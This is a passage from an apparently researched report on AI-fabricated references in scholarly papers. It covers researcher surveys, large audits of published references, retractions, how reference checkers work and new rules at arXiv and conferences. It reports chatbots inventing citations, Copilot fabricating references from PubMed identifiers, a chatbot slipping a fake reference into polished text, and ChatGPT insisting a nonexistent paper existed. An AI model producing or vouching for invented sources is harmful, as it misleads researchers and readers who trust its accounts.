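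Students have taken up AI even faster. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveys full-time undergraduates each year. Its 2025 survey of 1,041 students found that the share using generative AI for assessed work had risen from 53% to 88% in a year, and that summarising articles was among the most common uses (Freeman, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*). In the next survey, of 1,054 students, the share was 94% (Stephenson and Armstrong, *New HEPI and Kortext Report*). Now that nearly all students use AI, we can't tell from the share of users how many read the papers behind a summary and how many submit it unread.

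### The interests behind the surveys

Elsevier asked researchers what would increase their confidence in an AI tool. The most popular answer was automatic citation of references, chosen by 59%, while 55% chose training on high-quality peer-reviewed content. Elsevier owns a lot of such content and sells research tools, so these answers also help its marketing. The answers don't show that references make a tool more reliable. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, even randomly chosen links may have raised trust slightly.

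In its press release, Wiley presents growing doubt as a sign of maturity and points out that 73% of researchers look to publishers for guidance on AI. The company also works to give AI developers access to scholarly content. Kortext, which sponsors the student survey, sells digital learning products to universities. A sponsor can choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise, although these commercial interests don't mean that the figures are false.

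AI companies have reason to play down the work of checking AI output, so their reports of it deserve some weight. In a survey described in a Google-led study, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), more than 600 scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they also reported substantial demand for ways to verify its output. OpenAI surveyed 251 scientists who used ChatGPT, and about 45% said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited its value, according to 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*.

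### How far to believe the answers

The low response to the reviewer survey is a serious weakness. Fang and colleagues contacted 3,010 CHI authors and 3,445 AAAI authors, and the completion rates were 4.25% and 2.84%. The people who did answer may care more about citations than those who ignored the email. Suppose one reviewer in five checks citations carefully, and careful reviewers are three times as likely to complete the survey. They would then make up

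(3 × 0.2) / (3 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 43%

of the responses. These rates are invented, but the example shows how a survey could double the apparent share of careful reviewers without anyone giving a false answer. Inviting more people would not correct this.

The survey also left out authors in China because they could not redeem the $10 gift card offered as payment. Chinese researchers were much more favourable to AI in Elsevier's survey, so their absence could affect the results on AI assistance in particular.

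People may also overstate how much they check. In the Oxford University Press survey, 80% said they always cross-check AI output for reliability, and 83% said they had established practices for checking the sources it cites. The 83% is hard to interpret because 15% of those in science, technology and medicine, 18% of social scientists and 35% of those in the arts and humanities never use AI in their research. If everyone answered the question about sources, then almost every AI user has such practices, unless some non-users also said they did. If only AI users answered, the share of all respondents with such practices is below 83%. The 80% who said they always cross-check is far above the rates at which Asta's users followed links from its reports, though those users had other ways to check.

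Respondents who say they "always cross-check" could mean anything from searching for a title to reading the paper. Researchers would learn more by asking them what they did with the last reference AI gave them, and listing the possible checks separately.

Admissions of carelessness are more believable than claims of diligence, because people have little reason to invent them. The true number who pasted in unchecked entries is therefore probably at least the 39 of 94 who admitted it. Many researchers also hide how they use AI. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors don't acknowledge the extent of their use. In a *Nature* poll of 5,000 researchers, described by Library Learning Space (2025), relatively few said they used AI to prepare manuscripts, and those who did often hadn't disclosed it.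 An anonymous questionnaire makes honesty easier, but some people may be just as guarded in their answers.

Survey answers can mislead even when respondents are honest. In the GhostCite survey, 24 of 30 reviewers said they had never suspected a submission of containing fabricated references, but such references have passed peer review and appeared in print.

Usage records avoid some of these problems, though they measure something narrower. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when the task needed greater expertise. These follow-ups are an imperfect measure of how often scientists check answers, because a scientist may only want a shorter paragraph,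 or may leave the chat to read the cited paper without sending a follow-up.

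## Audits of references in published papers

Fabricated references have become much more common in published papers and preprints since 2024, but estimates of how common they are vary widely. Two large audits cover biomedical journal articles from the same archive, and one implies about 24 times as many fabrications per paper as the other. Most of that gap probably arises because the audit with the lower figure checked only references with a PubMed number, and an invented paper has no PubMed number of its own.

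### How a fabricated reference gets into print

When a fabricated reference appears in a journal, the author has usually failed to check it, and the co-authors, reviewers and editors have missed it. An audit can't show which of them looked at the reference, and it leaves out fabrications that someone caught before publication.

The published rate therefore reveals little about how careful people are. Let *m* be the share of references that come from language models, *f* the share of those that are fabricated, and *c* the share of fabrications that people catch before publication. The rate in print is

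*m* × *f* × (1 − *c*).

One estimate for biomedical journals is that 0.27% of published references are fabricated. Suppose 10% of the references that models supply are fabricated. If models supply 5% of all references, people must be catching 46% of the fabrications. If models supply 20%, people must be catching about 87%. The audits don't measure the share that models supply, so the same published rate is consistent with both careless authors and fairly careful ones.

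Some authors check their references and still miss a fabricated one. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, described his near miss in 林姿辰's interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026). He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that chatbots invent references, had checked all the citations. A journal editor then questioned one of them, and it turned out that the chatbot had added a reference to a paper that didn't exist.

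Topaz, who led the test of 26 models described earlier, also led an audit of published papers, which appeared as a letter in *The Lancet*. The letter, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that produce papers for sale) as possible causes of fabricated references, besides careless use of AI.

Authors can also copy a bad reference. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a paper on AugMix, a machine-learning method, in 16 papers at three conferences. They suspect the error came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, because the button supplied that title. The AugMix paper is real, so only the details of the reference are wrong, but an invented title can spread the same way.

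An audit may itself be wrong. In January 2026, the first version of an audit of 50 survey papers about AI reported that 17.0% of their references could not be found. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, puts the rate of fabrication at 0.14%. The first version had extracted the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made valid identifiers look false. The corrected version traced 731 of the 939 references previously called phantoms to entries in the survey papers' source files, and none of those was fabricated. It did find 13 fabricated references, but nine were in papers from which the first version had extracted no references.

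### Counting titles that don't exist

*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao and colleagues, covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Some are preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review, from arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest are a 10% random sample of the biomedical journal articles in PubMed Central.

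They looked only for titles that don't exist, in four steps:

1. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of scholarly work. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They had GPT-4o-mini remove entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. After correcting badly extracted titles and searching again, they had 1.54% left.
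3. They looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if Google Scholar had a clear match or showed that several papers had cited it.
4. They tracked how the share of titles that were still unmatched changed over time.

Some real references always fail a search like this because catalogues have gaps and software misreads titles. The unmatched share stayed fairly level until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, then rose sharply. The researchers treat the earlier level as the normal error rate and count only the excess as fabrications. For example, if 100 of every 10,000 references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 127 do now, the estimate is 27 fabrications per 10,000 references, or 0.27%, although nobody can tell which of the 127 are fabricated. Epidemiologists estimate heatwave deaths in much the same way, by subtracting the usual number of deaths from the total.

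| Collection | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections for the whole of 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued. PubMed Central has one of the lower rates but accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total because it has so many papers.

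The researchers consider the estimate conservative, partly because their method accepts any reference with a real title. That could leave out a lot. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, checked references in computing-education papers by hand and found 30 fabrications. Seventeen of them combined a real title with false details, always including at least one invented or wrongly credited author. A title search would have passed all 17. (Strictly, these are real works with wrong details.)

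The estimate could also be too high if the normal rate of error has risen for other reasons. One possible reason is that catalogues have had less time to add the works from 2024 and 2025 cited in a 2025 paper than the works cited in a 2020 paper. If the normal rate was 1% and rose by a tenth, the increase of 0.1 percentage points would make up more than a third of the estimate for PubMed Central.

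Two further results suggest that language models caused much of the rise. Fields on arXiv whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had higher rates of fabricated references (correlation 0.44), and the same pattern held for individual papers. But fast-moving fields probably use more AI and cite more new works, so the correlation doesn't fully rule out gaps in the catalogues as an explanation.

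The rise was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. In the interview with 林姿辰, Topaz attributes the delay in biomedicine to the 100 to 200 days papers typically take from submission to publication. That can't explain why the steepest rise on preprint servers came at the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came with AI search and research assistants that add citations automatically. Their data don't record which tools the authors used, so this is a guess.

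### Which papers and authors

Most affected papers have only a few bad references. The share of papers with at least one rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few bad papers can't explain the increase. SSRN is a partial exception, because the share of papers with at least half unmatched rose by 2.0 points there. In a smaller sample, the 50 AI surveys in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, two surveys contained 11 of the 13 fabrications.

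Papers with fabricated references tend to have less experienced authors. Before 2023, their last authors had published 27.4% fewer papers in PubMed Central and 73.2% fewer on SSRN than last authors on similar papers from the same field and month. Someone new to a field is less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of fabricated references, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list.

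By 2025, the less experienced authors were publishing about as much as the others. Zhao and colleagues consider this consistent with evidence that language models increase output, especially for newer researchers. But people starting out in 2022 would normally publish more by 2025 anyway.

### Credit for papers nobody wrote

A fabricated reference can still name real people. On arXiv, the names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match any known author. Authors who did match had, on average, 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The names were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to be male.

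This fits Niimi's finding that models reproduce heavily cited works best, since prominent authors' names probably appear often in the training data. However, matching names to people is error-prone. A made-up reference to a "Wei Zhang" could match many researchers, and those with many publications may be the easiest to match. The researchers accepted a match only when the citing paper was close in subject to the person's earlier work, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

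The real references in affected papers also favoured prominent authors, compared with the references in similar papers from the same month and subfield. This could matter more than the fabrications, because the real papers that models recommend far outnumber the invented ones that end up in print. If researchers let a model choose what they cite, well-known scholars may gain citations at the expense of people who did equally relevant work. But the comparison didn't match authors on experience, and inexperienced authors may cite famous papers more often whether or not they use AI.

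### What moderators and journals let through

ArXiv's moderators decide whether a submission is suitable to post, but they don't systematically check its references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 submissions that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were fabricated, 4.5 times the share in accepted ones. Moderators rejected many of the papers with the most fabricated references, presumably for other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation, because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects.

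The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing references that matched no catalogue entry with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. This figure may be too high if the method mistook real works missing from the catalogues for fabrications, since nobody had any reason to remove those. It also excludes preprints that no journal published, including any that editors rejected because of their references.

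A prestigious journal offers only limited protection. Rates were clearly higher in the least influential tenth of journals in PubMed Central and clearly lower in the most influential tenth. Between these extremes, rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no consistent trend by influence.

### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz and colleagues checked 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references. The researchers kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives to each article it lists.

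Software looked up the article with that number and compared it with the details in the reference. When the two didn't match, further filters removed errors in the data, and Claude 3.5 Haiku removed references whose titles seemed to be loose versions of real ones. For example, "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" was probably shortened from a much longer title about people with intellectual disabilities. The software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed a reference as fabricated only if none of them had it.

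The software flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries without seeing the software's verdicts and estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated. If that holds for the full set, about 3,700 of the 4,046 are fabricated. The researchers did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed.

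Some cases look like more than a single careless mistake. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, 18 of the 30 references in one article were fake. Topaz told 林姿辰 about 11 papers on unrelated subjects that one journal published within a year, all with the same two names among their authors. The papers contained 15 fabricated references.

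Topaz also said that review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. He attributed the difference to reviews' longer reference lists and to researchers often using AI to summarise literature. The figures can't separate these explanations because they count fabrications per paper rather than per reference. If reviews have 57% more references than other papers, their longer lists alone would explain the difference.

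### Why the two large audits differ

In the PubMed Central sample that Zhao and colleagues used, 374,807 papers had 19,245,787 references, or 51.3 per paper. At a rate of 0.27%, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers would be

0.0027 × 51.3 × 10,000 ≈ 1,390.

Topaz and colleagues found 56.9 per 10,000 papers, about 24 times fewer.

The gap is larger when the figures are compared for similar dates. The first figure, 1,390, is for August 2025, while the second is for early 2026, when fabrications were more common. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. The first figure is 27 times that, and the audit's rate for August was probably even lower.

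The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which probably explains most of the difference. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could include it only if the model, the author or some software had attached another paper's identifier to it. Fabricated references without an identifier were among the 23% that the audit excluded. Topaz and colleagues describe that group as mainly websites, books and reports. *Practical Neurology*, a medical magazine, lists the exclusion among the audit's limitations.

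The audit excluded 28.5 million references, or about 115,000 per 10,000 papers, and the missing fabrications could be among them. About 1.2% of the excluded references would have to be fabricated to explain the difference between the two audits, which is roughly 1,340 fabrications per 10,000 papers. That rate is high but possible, because nearly every invented article would be in this group. Searching for the titles in a sample of the excluded references would show whether the fabrications are there.

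The *Lancet* audit's filters also favour the citing author. If a model rewrites a real paper's title so heavily that a title search fails, Zhao and colleagues would count the reference as unmatched, while Topaz and colleagues would try to identify the real paper and class the reference as an error. If the normal rate of unmatched titles has risen, the figure of 1,390 is already too high.

The gap is smaller when measured in affected papers. One paper in 458 is about 22 per 10,000. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of affected papers rose by at least two percentage points in every collection, or 200 per 10,000, about nine times as many. If the rise in PubMed Central was close to that minimum, its affected papers would average about seven fabrications each. That fits poorly with the claim that the fabrications are thinly spread, although the two figures may not cover the same months.

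The figure in the headline of Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) is therefore close to a minimum. The other audit's estimate is broader but less certain. The increase is better established than either estimate, because two quite different methods both found a sharp rise starting in mid-2024.

### Smaller audits

In smaller audits, researchers can check suspicious references by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Xu and colleagues covered eight AI and computer-security conferences, and Denny and colleagues covered computing education, including its main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium.

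| Audit | Earlier share of papers affected | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.89% (average, 2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Denny and colleagues, SIGCSE symposium only | Not given (3 references in 2025) | 2.3% (2026; 17 references) |

The invalid references counted in the middle row include real papers cited with badly wrong titles. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, so more than half of the 2025 figure may be ordinary human error. Subtracting the average for those earlier years leaves an excess of 0.72 percentage points.

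Checking by hand removes many false alarms. Software flagged at least one reference in 2,950 of the papers that Sakai and colleagues examined, but they confirmed a fabrication in only 295. They found one in about 5% of the papers with a single flagged reference and in 77% of those with four or more. One flagged reference is therefore weak evidence against an author, much weaker than several in the same paper.

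Different methods give very different estimates of how many papers contain fabricated references, even for one conference. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the AI-detection company GPTZero confirmed at least 100 fabricated references in 51 of 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers (about 1%). *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 such references and counted 53 affected papers, 92% of which had only one or two fabrications. But according to *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely fabrications in roughly one in twenty papers from NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025.

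False alarms could account for part of that difference. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested RefChecker, a program by Russinovich, on 104 references from three documents. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. GPTZero, by contrast, counted only confirmed cases and may have missed many.

The broadest estimate, by *Nature* and the firm Grounded AI, suggests that tens of thousands of works published in 2025 may contain invalid references generated by AI, according to Retraction Watch.

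### When a fabricated title passes the check

A fabricated title can become harder to detect each time someone cites it. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how Google Scholar contributes to this. Take the fictitious paper on napping by Hartmann and Osei from the opening section:

1. A chatbot invents the reference, and three authors include it in their papers.
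2. Google Scholar reads those papers' reference lists but can't find the napping paper itself. It creates an entry marked "[CITATION]", with the title and a count of three citations but no abstract or text.
3. The student searches for the exact title, finds the entry and concludes that the paper exists.
4. She cites it, and the count rises to four.

These entries have a legitimate use, because many real works exist only in print or on websites that Google Scholar doesn't cover. Tay thinks a title probably needs citations from several papers before it gets an entry.

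Tay describes a case in which a nonexistent paper had 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so a person may have made the original mistake. However, those papers came from poor-quality sources, and Tay doubts their dates. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the nonexistent paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it.

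An audit can also mistake a fabricated reference for a real one. In their third step, Zhao and colleagues accept a title if Google Scholar has an entry showing that several papers have cited it, so they don't count a fabrication once it has spread widely enough. They also found that since 2024 a growing share of references have led only to such entries. Xu and colleagues were stricter and rejected a 2018 article on computer hardware that appeared only in Google Scholar's citation records, because its volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal. They acknowledge that such a reference may point to a real document that outsiders can't see.

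A person can introduce a fabricated reference without using AI. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a paper from the 2024 ACL conference. The conference published no such paper, yet other papers cite it. Because an author could have copied the entry in good faith, the researchers argue that a fabricated reference alone doesn't prove the use of a language model, though it does show that the author never opened the cited paper.

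According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create entries for works they can't find, which makes them safer for this check. But if their software matches too loosely, it may link a fabricated reference to a similar real paper and wrongly credit that paper with a citation. A stronger check is to look for the article in the journal's own table of contents, or to open it.

### Invented authors and AI-written sources

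Opening a cited document doesn't help if a machine produced the document too. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) examines names that language models tend to give to fictional experts, often in the same pairs, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The researchers searched for these names on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, and found 1,655 records credited to the invented authors. Automated software had apparently registered the records within 60 days. The records had false publication dates and named journals that don't exist.

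Anyone with a free account can upload a document to Zenodo and receive a DOI, the permanent identifier that readers associate with published research. Maiberg (2026) reports in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar also index works by these authors without verifying them. A reference to one of these documents would pass a check that the document exists and its DOI works. An author's name alone doesn't prove anything, since *The Ghost Couple* acknowledges that real researchers may share it.

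AI search tools also cite AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which classed about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

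The questions came from the general public, and the researchers couldn't analyse PDF files, the format of many scholarly papers, so the rate for academic questions may be quite different. The true share could also be higher, because Pangram missed 31% of a sample of articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. AI-written pages aren't necessarily wrong, but a reader who opens a link to confirm a generated summary and finds the same claim on a page written by another model may have found only a second unverified answer.

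## Retracted papers, and the checks that journals and conferences have added

Several researchers whose papers were retracted had used AI for what looked like routine help with references and had not checked the result. Some journals and conferences now screen reference lists with software, and some have begun to penalise authors for invented references. The software detects most invented titles, but more than half of its alarms can be false. It also can't check whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it.

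### How the references got through

On 6 July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on immune structures in the ageing brain, nine months after publishing it. As 李 and 梅 (2026) explain in *谁的锅？*, the two authors asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references. They did not check the results before submitting. Most of the commentary's more than ten references matched nothing in public databases.

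The authors had asked Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into references, which a database does reliably and a language model may not be able to do at all. A PubMed identifier is an arbitrary number, so a model that doesn't look it up can use only the digits and the rest of the request to write a plausible reference on the subject. The authors may have read real papers and noted their numbers correctly, in which case the fabrication began only when Copilot formatted the list. The journal trusted the list and noticed the unverifiable references only later. The authors had also generated the commentary's figure with AI, which *PNAS* forbids unless the software is the subject of the research.

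In another case, *China Population and Development Studies*, a Springer Nature journal, published "Forty Years of Fertility Transition in Hong Kong" in October 2025 and retracted it on 15 December because AI had invented some of the references. The lead author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and the corresponding author was a professor there who trusted the student. 李 and 梅 report that the professor asked for the retraction and gave up his post as associate dean, while the student faced disciplinary procedures. Like a reader of the published paper, a professor looking over a student's reference list sees plausible entries from someone he has reason to trust, but he can easily ask the student for copies of the cited papers.

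The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper on AI in the pharmaceutical industry on 28 May 2026. Its only author was a high school student, according to Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026). The journal's notice, *Retraction: Relational accountability in AI-driven pharmaceutical practices* (2026), states that the author used AI "to identify and understand referenced sources", did not declare this use and did not adequately verify the references. The notice also cites evidence of "peer review manipulation", which the publisher declined to explain, so the case is a poor test of how well honest reviewers spot invented references.

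In July, the same journal retracted a paper on the Enhanced Games, a sports event that allows doping, after a critique in another journal, *Bioethics*, questioned its references. According to *Retraction: Panem, corticoids and circenses* (2026), the author claimed to have written the text and to have used AI only to understand the sources. That can't fully explain the references to papers that don't exist, which the author must have taken from another source.

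Maxim Topaz had a near miss, caught by a journal's staff, even though he had checked his citations. If the chatbot added the reference in a round of polishing after his check, even a careful check would have missed it. He told MedPage Today for *Tip of iceberg* (2026) that the episode left him "deeply embarrassed" and prompted his audit of published papers.

### What single cases can show

These cases show that fabricated references can come from tools authors use for formatting or polishing. A survey would miss this if its only question were whether researchers ask AI for references.

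We can't tell from these cases how common each route is. When the *Lancet* audit came out, publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810 affected papers, leaving 98.4% without any action, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. Journals probably act soonest when a paper has many bad references or someone complains, so the public cases are unlikely to be typical. Retraction notices also rely heavily on authors' own accounts, and an author suspected of fabrication has good reason to say the error was accidental.

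Outsiders often find fabricated references after publication. Retraction Watch mentions a librarian who discovered that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature article did not exist, and a reader who found fabricated references in an ethics paper on whistleblowing. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial in which the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* themselves cited nonexistent articles, wrong journals and wrong author names. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the editorial after the editors couldn't explain the errors.

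Scholars named in fabricated references may never hear about them. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that Sarah Richardson was surprised when the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed her about an invented citation involving her work, though she had seen such citations in her students' essays.

### How a reference checker works

Xu and colleagues published the design of CiteVerifier, the program they used for their audit of conference papers. It handles each reference in four steps:

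1. It extracts the title, authors, year and place of publication. If the standard software fails, a language model tries instead.
2. It looks for the title in its record of earlier searches, then in a catalogue of computer science and in Google Scholar, and then on the open web. If it finds no match, the language model reads the reference again, in case the software garbled the title, and the search restarts.
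3. It compares the title with every candidate and keeps the highest similarity score.
4. It flags the reference if that score is 0.9 or lower.

The score is based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. A common way to convert the distance into a score is

1 − distance / length of the longer title.

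The title of the fictitious napping paper, "Napping and vocabulary retention in primary schools", has 51 characters. A reference with "nursery" instead of "primary" has a distance of 5, so it scores 1 − 5/51 = 0.902 and passes. A reference with "secondary" has a distance of 6 and a title of 53 characters, so it scores 1 − 6/53 = 0.887 and gets a flag. Both references have the same kind of mistake, and any fixed threshold will separate some pairs like this.

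Xu and colleagues chose 0.9 because the titles of real papers rarely scored that low. Only 0.4% of references to real papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of model-generated references.

### Why so many flags are false alarms

Suppose a journal checks 10,000 references, of which 30 are fabricated, and the program flags all 30. It also flags 0.4% of the 9,970 real ones, or about 40. The share of flagged references that are fabricated is then

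30 / (30 + 40) = 43%.

More than half the flags are false alarms. The program wrongly flags only 0.4% of real references, but real references are so much more common than fabricated ones that these errors outnumber the correct flags.

In the audit by Xu and colleagues, only 739 of 2,530 flagged references (29%) were invalid. People found 1,301 of the others by searching harder, and the remaining 490 were websites, blogs and other non-academic sources. The program raised fewer false alarms than in the example above, about 8 per 10,000 references, because the team had first removed flags caused by garbled text. But invalid references were also much rarer, at 3.4 per 10,000.

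Flags would become even less reliable if models invented fewer references. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated any. If the number of fabrications in the example fell from 30 to 5, only 5 of about 45 flags, or 11%, would be right. Published rates may not fall that far, because the experiment asked for short literature reviews, in which a model can choose works it knows. When Topaz and colleagues asked for one particular missing reference, even models released in 2026 often made one up.

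Publicly available checkers can raise far more false alarms than CiteVerifier did. Badalova and Mayr tested five on three documents with 104 references, including 33 that were fabricated or had other problems:

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
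| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the bad references. At the same rates, in a set of 10,000 references with 30 fabrications, it would catch about 16 fabrications and wrongly flag about 2,800 good references. The test used only three documents, too few for a precise estimate, and some of the errors came from extracting references from PDF files. Badalova and Mayr recommend using these tools only for a first screening and having a person check the title, authors, identifier and place of publication of each flagged reference.

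A checker can avoid many false alarms by requiring more evidence before flagging a reference. About nine in ten flags in the *Lancet* audit were correct because its software required both a missing title and a mismatched identifier. However, the software could not check references without a PubMed identifier.

It is harder to know how many fabrications a checker misses. Xu and colleagues examined 400 references that their program had passed and found none invalid. But a sample of 400 can't rule out that as many as 0.75% of the passed references are invalid, which is about 22 times the rate of invalid references they reported.

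### Why unsupported citations pass

CiteVerifier compares only titles, so a real article about napping and mood passes even if a paper cites it for a claim about vocabulary. To catch that error, software would need the article's text, which may be behind a paywall, and would have to judge whether the text supports the claim.

Tay attributes almost all fabricated references to general-purpose chatbots that answer without looking anything up. He argues that the main problem left with academic search tools is that they cite real papers for claims those papers don't support. As more researchers switch to tools that search, fabricated references may become a less important problem, even as title checkers get better at catching them.

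Veracity, a tool from the firm Grounded AI, also flags references that are irrelevant or that cite retracted work, according to a feature in *Nature* (2026).

Authors can also use a title checker to hide a problem. If the checker flags an invented reference in a draft, the author can replace it before submitting with any real paper that has a suitable title. The new reference will pass, but readers may be worse off, because they now have to read the cited paper to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

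### What the new rules require

In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv clarified that authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year ban. Thomas Dietterich, chair of its computer science section, said that authors may use AI but that each is responsible for the whole paper, "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

ArXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that don't exist and stray comments from the model, such as an instruction to insert the actual data. TechSpot reports that moderators must verify the evidence first and that authors can appeal.

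A leftover comment is much stronger evidence of AI use than a nonexistent reference, because an author may have copied the reference from someone else's paper. Research-integrity specialists welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

In 2026, ACL, a leading language technology conference, checked the final versions of papers it had accepted after peer review and found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100, according to Badalova and Mayr. Its organisers issued a statement on "desk rejecting" such papers, which means rejecting them without sending them to reviewers. One of the statement's authors also wrote HalRef, the checker that wrongly flagged 53 of 71 good references in Badalova and Mayr's test. Badalova and Mayr don't report whether ACL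 used HalRef, but any conference that did would need people to confirm each flag.

Other organisations rely on warnings and disclosure. Xu and colleagues report that the organisers of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, warned authors about fabricated citations, and that the publisher IEEE requires authors to disclose AI use. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* treated undeclared AI use as misrepresentation in its July retraction. But disclosure alone would not have prevented a near miss like Topaz's, because an author can honestly declare that AI polished the text without knowing that it also added a reference.

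Several journals now use software to check references. According to 李 and 梅, a spokesperson for the *Science* journals told the news site STAT that their automated checks had not yet found a fabricated reference in any published paper. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also had tools to verify citations, while the publisher PLOS was still looking for a suitable one. These are the journals' own accounts, and the software may have found no fabrications because there are none or because it misses them.

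Researchers disagree about what journals should do when a published paper contains fake references. Retraction Watch reports that Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly because this might make authors check more carefully. According to Columbia Nursing, Topaz and his co-authors call for corrections or retractions where fake references compromise a paper's conclusions. Under their approach, a paper reporting a sound experiment could stand despite one invented reference in its introduction, but an editor would have to judge how much each reference matters.

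Researchers seem to support automatic checks. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 66 of 94 respondents strongly supported checking references in submission systems, and only three opposed it. But 86 of the 94 held authors mainly responsible for accurate citations. Xu and colleagues recommend that conferences ask authors to confirm that they have verified their references and give reviewers a short summary of the riskiest ones.

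### Teaching students to check

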